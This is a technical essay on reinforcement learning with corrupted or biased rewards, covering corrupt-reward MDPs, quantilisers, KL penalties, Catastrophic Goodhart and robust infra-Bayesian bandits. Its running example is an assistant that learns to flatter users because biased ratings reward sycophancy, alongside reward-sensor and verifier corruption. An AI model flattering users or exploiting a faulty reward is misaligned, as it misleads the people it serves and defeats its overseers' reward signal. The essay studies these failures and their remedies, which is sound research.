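Suppose an assistant can give accurate answers, which are worth 0.7 to users on average, or flattering ones, which are worth 0.6. Users rate accurate answers correctly but overrate flattering ones by 0.2, so flattering answers get an average rating of 0.8. A learner that explores properly will settle on flattery. Its average regret on the observed ratings tends to zero, which looks like success to anyone who sees only the ratings, but it keeps losing an average of 0.1 in true value every round.

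Over a million rounds, C is 200,000. Tsallis-INF, the algorithm with the best guarantee in the earlier comparison, limits true regret to about C plus a small term for learning. That limit is useless here, because even an assistant that flattered every user would have a true regret of only 100,000.

C is also a poor guide to the harm, because a constant bias does lasting harm only if it changes which action looks best. If users overrated flattering answers by only 0.05, C would still be 50,000, but flattering answers would get an average rating of 0.65 and the learner would settle on accurate ones.

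*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward model's scores. The paper's analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so it leaves no room for errors from scarce data. It attributes sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, to people's preferences and not to a failure of reward modelling. (A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known real case.)

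### Two worlds with the same ratings

If accurate answers get an average rating of 0.7 and flattering ones 0.8, users may be rating honestly, in which case flattering answers really are worth 0.8 and are the better choice. Users may instead be overrating flattery enough that accurate answers are the better choice. More ratings don't help distinguish these cases, because both would produce exactly the same ratings.

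A learner behaves the same way with biased and honest users if their ratings are the same. If it flatters users in a fraction s of rounds, it loses 0.1s per round when users are biased and 0.1(1−s) when they are honest. These losses add up to 0.1, so at least one of them must be 0.05 or more. Choosing by coin toss in every round loses 0.05 per round on average in either case, so no algorithm has a better worst case.

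*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves similar limits for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check accepts or rejects each output. The check can accept wrong outputs, such as code that passes every available test but fails on inputs the tests omit. The paper compares a world in which all accepted outputs are correct with one in which some are wrong. The complete training record, including the model's probabilities and gradients, has the same distribution in both worlds. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often whether or not there are errors.

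Moya and colleagues show that even when some accepted outputs are known to be wrong, no correction based on the training record can guarantee fewer wrong outputs without also reducing the number of correct ones. Swapping the two groups leaves the record unchanged, so an update that helps under one labelling does harm under the other. More feedback from the same check has the same limitation.

People who learn from their own experience can be just as hard to interpret. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses among options by posterior sampling while an AI system watches the choices but not the results. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 40% and 20% of the time then seem to succeed 70% and 60%. An unbiased user whose options really had those higher rates would make the same choices with the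 same probabilities, so the system can't tell the two users apart however long it watches.

### Corrupt reward decision processes

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this problem in environments where actions affect later situations. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has three parts:

- a finite set of states and actions, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
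- a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state;
- a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the learner observes there.

The corruption depends on the state, so it recurs on every visit to that state. In the flattery example, each kind of answer is a state. The corruption function leaves the reward of 0.7 for accurate answers unchanged and raises the reward for flattering ones from 0.6 to 0.8. Everitt and colleagues also describe a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. They measure regret using true rewards.

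A no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state whose true reward was r has true reward 1 − r, and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The learner therefore behaves identically in both, so if it earns G over T rounds in the original world, it earns T − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and least any policy could earn in the original world. The most any policy could earn in the mirror world is then T − m. The learner's regret is M − G in the original world and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the original world to maximize M − m gives the theorem.

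With many options, the worst-case loss is larger than the theorem indicates. Suppose ten options all appear to be worth 0.5. Whatever the learner does, it uses at least one of them in no more than a tenth of rounds. If that option is really worth 1 and the others 0, the learner loses at least 0.9 per round on average.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier. They assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the learner can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Even so, two kinds of learner can do almost as badly as possible.

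An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises observed reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reading, even though that reading may be false. A Bayesian agent that knows rewards may be corrupt treats them only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. With 100 states, two of which may be corrupt, either learner can lose 0.99 per round in the long run.

The Bayesian agent fails because visiting every state doesn't show which readings are false. Its prior and the readings eventually lead it to prefer one state. But the same readings could also come from a world with only two corrupt states, where the preferred state is worth 0.01 and the state with the lowest reading is worth 1. The agent behaves the same way in that world, so it still prefers the state worth 0.01.

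This result is about the worst-case world. On average, a Bayesian agent does as well as possible if its prior is correct. In the flattery example, an assistant that gives the biased-user world a 60% chance will always answer accurately, while one that gives it a 40% chance will soon always flatter. The ratings never change these probabilities, because they are equally likely in both worlds. A designer who rightly suspects that users are rewarding flattery can build in the right behaviour, but the assistant can't learn it from the ratings.

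### Checking a reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a robot's reward sensor gives a false reading in the shower, nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict that reading. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the learner observe a state's reward from other states too. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

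They prove that the learner can find every true reward in finite expected time if each state meets one of two conditions:

- the learner can observe its reward from at least one state that is known to be free of corruption;
- the learner can observe its reward from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt.

If at most q of 2q + 1 observations are false, at least q + 1 are correct and agree with one another, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Sometimes fewer are enough. If q is 1, two observations that agree must be correct, because a false value would require both states to be corrupt.

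Ordinary ratings fail this test in the flattery example because they are only one source of evidence about flattering answers, and one is more than 2q only if q is zero. Suppose the company adds an expert review and a later check of whether the answer helped. The ratings give flattering answers a value of 0.8, and the other two sources both give 0.6. If at most one source is corrupt, the true value must be 0.6. With only the ratings and the expert review, the learner would see that they disagreed but couldn't tell which was wrong.

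If flattery sways all of a thousand users, they don't count as a thousand independent checks. The second condition would then require more than 2,000 sources, most of them unaffected by flattery. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for sensor faults, which depend on where the learner is, but say that an evaluator's systematic misjudgements probably need different assumptions. Flattery can cause such misjudgements, so an expert who also enjoys it would confirm the false rating.

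If the company has one source that it knows to be sound, a few hundred yes-or-no judgements from that source on each kind of answer would normally be enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.6, which a billion biased ratings can't do. But the theorem's time limit is much larger, because its proof relies on a random walk. For an open five-by-five grid with five actions, the limit is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps.

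Moya and colleagues' results support this remedy. Their method audits accepted outputs for correctness and uses the findings to adjust each training update. They prove that the next small update makes wrong outputs less likely and correct ones more likely, as long as the adjustment outweighs the effect of the faulty reward. In tests on contextual bandits and a language model, auditing some of the outputs reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. The method depends on trustworthy audits, and the proof does not guarantee the outcome at the end of training.

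The system can also learn from deliberate experiments. Biechy and colleagues show that it can identify a user with confirmation bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while the biased user discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of forced failures can distinguish the two as reliably as required. The test works because the system knows the true result of each trial. But it can't detect a user who sees every failure correctly and misses a fixed share of successes, because that user responds to forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

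A learner can also check rewards against one another if it knows which states should be similar. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually between neighbouring states and that corrupt ones stand out as spikes. Its algorithm repeatedly removes the state that conflicts most with the others until no conflicts remain. In two small grid worlds, it earned a true reward of 64, the best possible, while a standard learner earned 48. It needed about twice as many episodes as a standard learner given uncorrupted rewards. The method would not detect corruption that changes gradually, such as ratings that rise smoothly as answers become more flattering.

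### Choosing at random among good-looking options

When no independent check is available, a learner can limit the damage by optimising less aggressively. A quantiliser picks at random from the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes as "an error-tolerant framework for software agents".

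In Everitt and colleagues' version, the learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If the list has L states and at most q are corrupt, the chance of picking a sound one is at least 1 − q/L. A sound state gives at least δ, so the average loss per round is at most

1 − δ(1 − q/L).

They also assume that a fraction of at least 1 − δ of all n states makes the list, which follows if high rewards are common enough. The best threshold is then 1 − √(q/n), and the loss is at most

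1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

Even when every reward is sound, the cautious learner may lose up to 1 − δ per round because it doesn't try to pick the best state on its list.

| Share of states corrupt | Threshold δ | Largest loss per round | Largest loss if rewards are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

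These losses do not shrink over time, so regret grows linearly in every row. But when 0.1% of states are corrupt, the guarantee limits the loss to far less than the near-total loss the Bayesian agent can incur.

Quantilisation does little for the two-option flattery example. If both options are on the list, the learner has a 50% chance of settling on flattery, so its expected loss is 0.05 per round, the same as tossing a coin. Quantilisation would work better if only one in a thousand good-looking answers were flattering, but an assistant can add flattery to almost any answer, so flattering answers may be as common as plain ones.

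Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four good tiles with a reward of 0.9. They averaged the results over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Good tiles | True reward, standard learner (Q-learning) | True reward, quantiliser (range over three thresholds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
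| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

The quantiliser did much better when there were several good tiles, as the theory predicts. But these averages combine runs that settled on a good tile with runs that settled on the corrupt one.

Real systems usually can't stay in one rewarding state. Everitt and colleagues define a quantiliser for more general environments but call it unsuitable for practical use. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related version, so computation need not be the main obstacle.

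Taylor's original version starts from a trusted source of behaviour, such as human demonstrations, and imitates only the fraction f that scores highest. It therefore takes any action at most 1/f times as often as the demonstrators did. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the resulting guarantee. If the score never underestimates any action and overestimates the demonstrations by k on average, it overestimates the quantiliser's behaviour by at most k/f. Suppose 5% of the demonstrated answers are flattering and the score overrates only those, by 0.2 each, so k is 0.01. An assistant that imitates the highest-scoring tenth will flatter users at most half the time, and the score will overstate its value by at most 0.1.

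Carey also shows that if scores can underestimate actions without limit, imitating all the demonstrations has a better guarantee than quantilising. In his three simulated tasks, quantilisers outperformed learners that maximised the faulty score. Quantilisers did substantially better than plain imitation in only one task and somewhat worse in the other two. The case for quantilising over imitation is therefore weaker than the case for quantilising over full optimisation.

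*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where the trusted behaviour comes from and how designers should choose the fraction f. Lowering f seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. Designers don't trust the score, so they can't use it to find the safe limit.

### Penalties for moving away from the base model

During RLHF, language-model developers commonly use a softer restraint, subtracting from the reward β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model it started from. The optimal policy then multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β).

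In the flattery example, the penalty reduces the harm but can't reverse it. If the base model flatters half the time, training with a β of 0.1 raises that share to 73%, and a β of 0.02 raises it to 99%. Because the reward favors flattery, any finite penalty leaves the trained model worse than the base model. An infinitely strong penalty would keep the share at 50%, but then the model would learn nothing.

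*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a more severe failure that occurs when the error in the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but are no more useful than it.

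Suppose the base model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gives outputs scoring above 1,000,000 a total probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like the base model. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the policy's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.0003. With a higher threshold, the same gain would require even less KL divergence. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

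The KL penalty allows this because it depends on the average logarithm of the change in probability, so a tiny share of outputs can become billions of times more likely while adding little to the penalty. A quantiliser with a fixed fraction f can't do this because it makes no output more than 1/f times as likely. But a very selective quantiliser has a related problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied random selection from outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects outputs for their errors alone, and their average true value returns to that of the base model.

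Light tails are safer under certain conditions. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without bound. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. For example, if only mediocre answers have large errors, selecting the highest scores selects mediocre answers, even with light tails.

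Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters, and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and newer reward models may behave differently. The theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would be more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence than to find a policy that stays so close to the base model.

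Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, so thumbs-ups scored as 0 or 1 can't cause this failure. But a limit isn't always appropriate. In a trading system, for example, it would make the penalty for an unusually large loss the same as for any other loss beyond the limit.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead, using Rényi divergence, which penalises very large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. A fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward if the reward's tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³. This restrains extreme scores, but an assistant whose users consistently overrate flattery would still learn to flatter them.

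## Can a learner have guarantees without assuming that its model contains the truth?

A learner can have guarantees without assuming that its model contains the truth, but they are weaker. An agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy on a fixed list. A robust guarantee assumes that the learner has a true but incomplete description of the environment, and compares the learner's reward with the most that someone who knew only that description could be sure of earning. Agnostic guarantees work well when there are few actions. Robust guarantees apply to much larger problems, but they don't cover any reward beyond what the description ensures, and fast algorithms that achieve them exist only for special cases.

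### Agents inside the world they model

The guarantees for posterior sampling assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption is reasonable for a game with fixed rules, but Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that it is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. The world is computationally far more complex than the agent, so any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to work with. The agent is also part of the world, so an exact hypothesis would have to describe the agent's own reasoning.

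Other agents make it harder for a learner's model to contain the truth, because they may be as complex as the learner and may respond to what they expect it to do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions drivers who anticipate how a self-driving car will behave and users who adapt to a recommendation system.

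Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain the difficulty using an example in which two players, Alice and Bob, repeatedly play a known game. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, and wants low regret against every strategy in that class. But a strategy that achieves this may not itself belong to the class.

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the class contains every repeating cycle of up to three moves, such as rock, rock, paper. To do well against all of these, Bob has to watch Alice, work out her cycle and play the winning replies. His moves then depend on hers rather than following a fixed cycle, so Alice's model doesn't contain his strategy. They could add cycle-detecting strategies to the class, but doing well against those may require an even more sophisticated strategy.

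The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class of strategies that contains a good learner for that same class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, it remains open despite recent progress with reflective oracles. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the device. Until someone solves the problem, at least one player in a game between learners may have to learn with a false model.

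### Doing without a model

Tsallis-INF, one of the algorithms for corrupted rewards, has an agnostic guarantee because its regret bound of 4√(KT) + 1, for K arms and T rounds, holds however an adversary sets the rewards. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 5,700 for two arms but 4 million for a million arms, which is more than any learner could lose.

Kosoy and Pathak list further limits. If a bandit learner has to compete with infinitely many policies, a useful guarantee is impossible in general. In supervised learning, many natural problems are easy if we assume the model contains the truth but computationally intractable without that assumption. In reinforcement learning, agnostic guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data.

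Designers can handle infinitely many arms by assuming that each round's reward is a linear function of the arm, but they then rely again on a model that may be false. Bounds can allow for a misspecification error of ε, but Appel and Kosoy object that these typically need the model to be nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail badly outside a certain region.

### Partial descriptions

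In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proposes letting each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. She represents the rest with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, which is useful when nothing justifies choosing a single distribution.

The Ellsberg paradox shows why someone might reason this way. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of red can explain this, because if red is less than 50% likely, black is more than 50% likely. Suppose instead that a person allows any probability of red between 40% and 60% and judges each bet by its worst case. A bet that pays $100 if the chosen colour is drawn is then worth $50 with the first urn and $40 with the second.

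Kosoy first called her model the imprecise bandit, and later work calls it the robust bandit. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. One hypothesis is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In every round:

1. the learner chooses an arm;
2. an adversary, who sees the choice, picks any distribution from that arm's true credal set;
3. the learner observes an outcome drawn from that distribution;
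4. the learner receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

The guaranteed value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over the distributions in its credal set. If V* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis, then

Regret(T) = T·V* − expected total reward.

The adversary can act in every round without making regret linear, because V* is already calculated for the adversary's worst behavior. The adversary can represent anything the hypothesis leaves unspecified, so it needn't be a real opponent.

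In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents make a stable average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable, and residents may suddenly change their habits when a red light gets too long. The hypothesis fixes the average total and lets an adversary choose the split. Kosoy's algorithm then has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best light settings for the worst-case split.

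### What the benchmark ignores

Suppose a safe arm is worth 0.5 per round, and the learner knows only that a risky arm's expected reward always lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The guaranteed values are 0.5 and 0.2, so V* is 0.5.

| Risky arm's actual value | Arm played | Ordinary regret per round | Robust regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | safe | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | risky | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | safe | 0 | 0 |
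| 0.2 | risky | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Robust regret includes only shortfalls below 0.5, so a learner that always plays the safe arm has none, even if the risky arm is worth 0.9 throughout and the learner misses 400,000 in reward over a million rounds.

With so few arms, the learner doesn't have to accept this. Tsallis-INF would earn at least about 494,000 whatever the risky arm did, and at least about 894,000 if that arm was always worth 0.9. Kosoy acknowledges that adversarial algorithms can handle a small number of arms, but her framework is for problems with very many arms whose rewards needn't vary in any regular way.

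More specific hypotheses also raise the benchmark. Suppose the learner adds the hypothesis that the risky arm is always worth at least 0.8. If this is true, the original hypothesis is true as well, and a learner with low regret under both must earn nearly 0.8 or more on average. Appel and Kosoy make the general point that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or better.

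The example illustrates the benchmark, but the algorithms for larger problems don't cover hypotheses of this kind. Kosoy reports that hypotheses that only limit expected reward often lead to poor regret bounds. Her algorithm needs linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, like the fixed total of beach and cinema trips.

### Learning what the adversary can do

Kosoy's original algorithm came with no guarantee on computing time. Kosoy and Pathak therefore study a simpler case. Each arm x and each outcome y is a point in a ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. (A technical condition prevents the solutions from only grazing the edge of the outcome ball.)

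The learner combines an arm and an average outcome into a single vector, w = (1, x, y). The vectors that satisfy the true equations lie in a flat subspace, which the learner has to discover. Noise prevents it from identifying any direction of that subspace exactly, so it represents what it has learned as an ellipsoid, the set of vectors with

wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1.

The matrix V starts as the identity matrix divided by n, so the ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√n. The learner then works in blocks of n rounds:

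1. For each arm, it finds the average outcomes that would put w inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, it chooses that arm. Otherwise it finds the lowest reward among each arm's outcomes, and chooses the arm for which this is highest.
2. It plays the chosen arm n times and averages the outcomes.
3. If the resulting vector w lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds wwᵀ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid so that w falls inside it. Otherwise it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

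This procedure is optimistic, even though it looks for the worst case. The ellipsoid reflects only what the adversary has done so far, so the learner in effect assumes that the adversary can do nothing worse. The ellipsoid grows if the adversary does something new, and the learner loses nothing by not knowing about options the adversary never uses.

The regret bound comes from counting two kinds of block. If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, the learner had already allowed for its average outcome, so the average reward was at least the worst-case value the learner expected. Averages of n outcomes have an error of about 1/√n, so that value is at most about 1/√n below V*. Each such block therefore loses at most about √n in total, and since there are at most T/n of them, their combined loss is at most about T/√n.

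A block that stretches the ellipsoid may lose an amount proportional to n. But each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least √2, and the volume can't grow indefinitely because arms and outcomes are bounded. There can be only about log n such blocks. Total regret is therefore of order

n log n + T/√n.

Setting n to T^(2/3) makes both terms of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret of order 10,000.

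### Shorter blocks and the limits of computation

This algorithm wastes rounds by finishing a block even when the first few outcomes are clearly outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's improved version lets the block length vary, ending a block once the number of rounds in it, multiplied by wᵀV⁻¹w for the block's average outcome, reaches 1. It also considers every possible outcome, but adds λ·wᵀV⁻¹w to an outcome's reward so that outcomes far from the ellipsoid have less influence on the worst case.

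The regret in each block is then of order λ, plus about 1/λ per round. There are about log T blocks, so total regret is of order λ log T + T/λ. With λ = √T, this is √T up to logarithmic factors, or about 1,000 for a million rounds if those factors are ignored. No algorithm can achieve a better power of T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have a lower bound of order √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with improving their bound from T^(2/3) to √T.

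They also prove that the learner can choose its arms in polynomial time. Finding the arm with the best worst case means maximizing a minimum, which can be hard to compute. They rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single quadratic problem that an existing algorithm can solve as accurately as necessary.

These results describe growth rates and provide little information about short runs. With all the constants included, the √T bound falls below the largest possible loss only after more than 200 billion rounds, even for a favourable problem with two-dimensional arms and outcomes. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

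The polynomial-time result also depends on the exact shape of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak show that each of these changes makes it NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, instead of a ball.
- The equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

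The change to a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, is probably the most important in practice. If an assistant's only outcomes are a thumbs-up or nothing, the simplex is a line segment, which is also a one-dimensional ball, so the efficient algorithm still applies. It no longer applies when there is a long list of possible user responses.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Large problems will therefore need some other structure that a learner can exploit.

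### Which problems are learnable at all

Appel and Kosoy ignore computing time and ask when a robust learner can achieve regret of order T^q for some q below 1. Their framework allows almost any kind of action and observation. For example, an action can be a complete policy for an episode, and the observation can be the whole episode.

One answer depends on a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much regret the learner could still have under hypotheses within ε of its current estimates, if it randomises its actions as well as possible. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε^p, for some p up to 1, and the learner's estimates are accurate, then regret over T rounds is about T^(1−p/2). This is √T for p = 1 and T^(3/4) for p = 1/2. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for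 any q below 1. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly. For p = 1/2, the lower bound is only about √T.

For a finite list of hypotheses, the estimation method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, the market's odds serve as the learner's predictions, and the total wealth never changes. If the predictions kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible. This limits the total error to roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

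The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the predictions overstate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm is worth at least 0.7, and the arm is actually worth 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is too high, but it is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to linear robust bandits, where their regret bound grows linearly with the number of unknown parameters, rather than quadratically as in Kosoy's earlier result. They also apply it to episodes in which the adversary influences what happens after each action. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors.

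The best earlier bound for such episodes grew like T^(2/3). With rewards scaled the same way and constants ignored, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 50 million for ten states and five actions. Appel and Kosoy also say their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Worst-case reasoning can become inconsistent when information arrives partway through a plan. Suppose an assistant considers two hypotheses about its users and has no basis for assigning them probabilities.

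| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who are experts | 80% | 20% |
| Score of any answer to a novice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of a bold answer to an expert | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score of a cautious answer to an expert | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before a user arrives, a plan to answer experts boldly has an expected score of 0.66 under the first hypothesis and 0.44 under the second. A plan to answer them cautiously scores 0.42 and 0.48. The bold plan has the better worst case, 0.44 against 0.42.

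Now suppose an expert arrives. If the assistant applies Bayes' rule to each hypothesis separately, the worst case becomes 0.2 for a bold answer and 0.4 for a cautious one. It therefore drops its plan, even though the plan already covered what to do with experts. Bold answers do badly only under the second hypothesis, where experts are rare. The assistant accounted for that rarity when it made the plan, but updating each hypothesis separately discards it.

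Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, uses an update rule that avoids this. In the finite form that Aryal and colleagues use, each hypothesis is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The value of a return f is

λ·E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent judges a plan by its lowest value over all the pairs. After an observation, it updates each pair in two steps:

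1. It keeps only the part of μ that agrees with the observation, without scaling that part back up to a total probability of 1.
2. It adds the expected return from the cases just ruled out to b.

When the expert arrives, the first hypothesis keeps a probability of 0.8 and gains an offset of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The second keeps a probability of 0.2 and gains an offset of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A bold answer is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.66 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.44 under the second. The assistant keeps its plan because these values are the same as before.

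Finally, the agent rescales all the pairs in the same way, so that a return of 0 is worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1. Here it subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.5, which doesn't change the ranking of the plans. With only one pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

Infra-Bayesian agents average over uncertainty when they have justified probabilities for it and take the worst case over the rest, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

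### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues presented a working infra-Bayesian agent at a 2026 workshop. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores only the corner points of its set of pairs, which is enough because the update never creates new corner points.

Aryal and colleagues first checked, in four two-armed bandits, that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when it has a single pair. They then tested two arms whose success rates could change every round, within 30–70% for the first arm and 40–80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 40%. At worst, this loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while always playing the first arm can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents they compared it with started certain of one extreme combination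 of rates. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

Another experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy, taking only the closed box when accuracy was above 55%. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule and involved no learning.

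In their most informative experiment, Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with a greedy Bayesian agent and with posterior sampling. One arm succeeded 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also occasionally gave a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but took the worst case over whether the world was risky.

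| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | posterior sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | posterior sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
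| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | posterior sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the greedy Bayesian agent that had the right prior, and did far better than the agents whose priors gave risky worlds too little probability. But the Bayesian agents' hypotheses included both risky and non-risky worlds, so this experiment tested the effect of a wrong prior, not of a model that excludes the truth.

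The prior also had to be very wrong to cause this much damage. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent plays the trap. Under those conditions, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm succeeds more often will avoid the trap if it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%. A moderately cautious prior would therefore have prevented most of the damage.

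In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 out of a possible 40, so it played the worse arm about 99 times in 100. It learned which arm succeeded more often and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. It therefore collected almost no evidence that the world was safe. Aryal and colleagues present this as a trade-off for robustness, and say that their agent's regret is still linear.

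### Is the weaker guarantee worth having?

According to Kosoy, assuming less means accepting a weaker notion of regret. Appel and Kosoy defend this notion by citing an earlier result for episodes with an adversary. In that setting, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length, and measuring regret against the guaranteed value avoids this.

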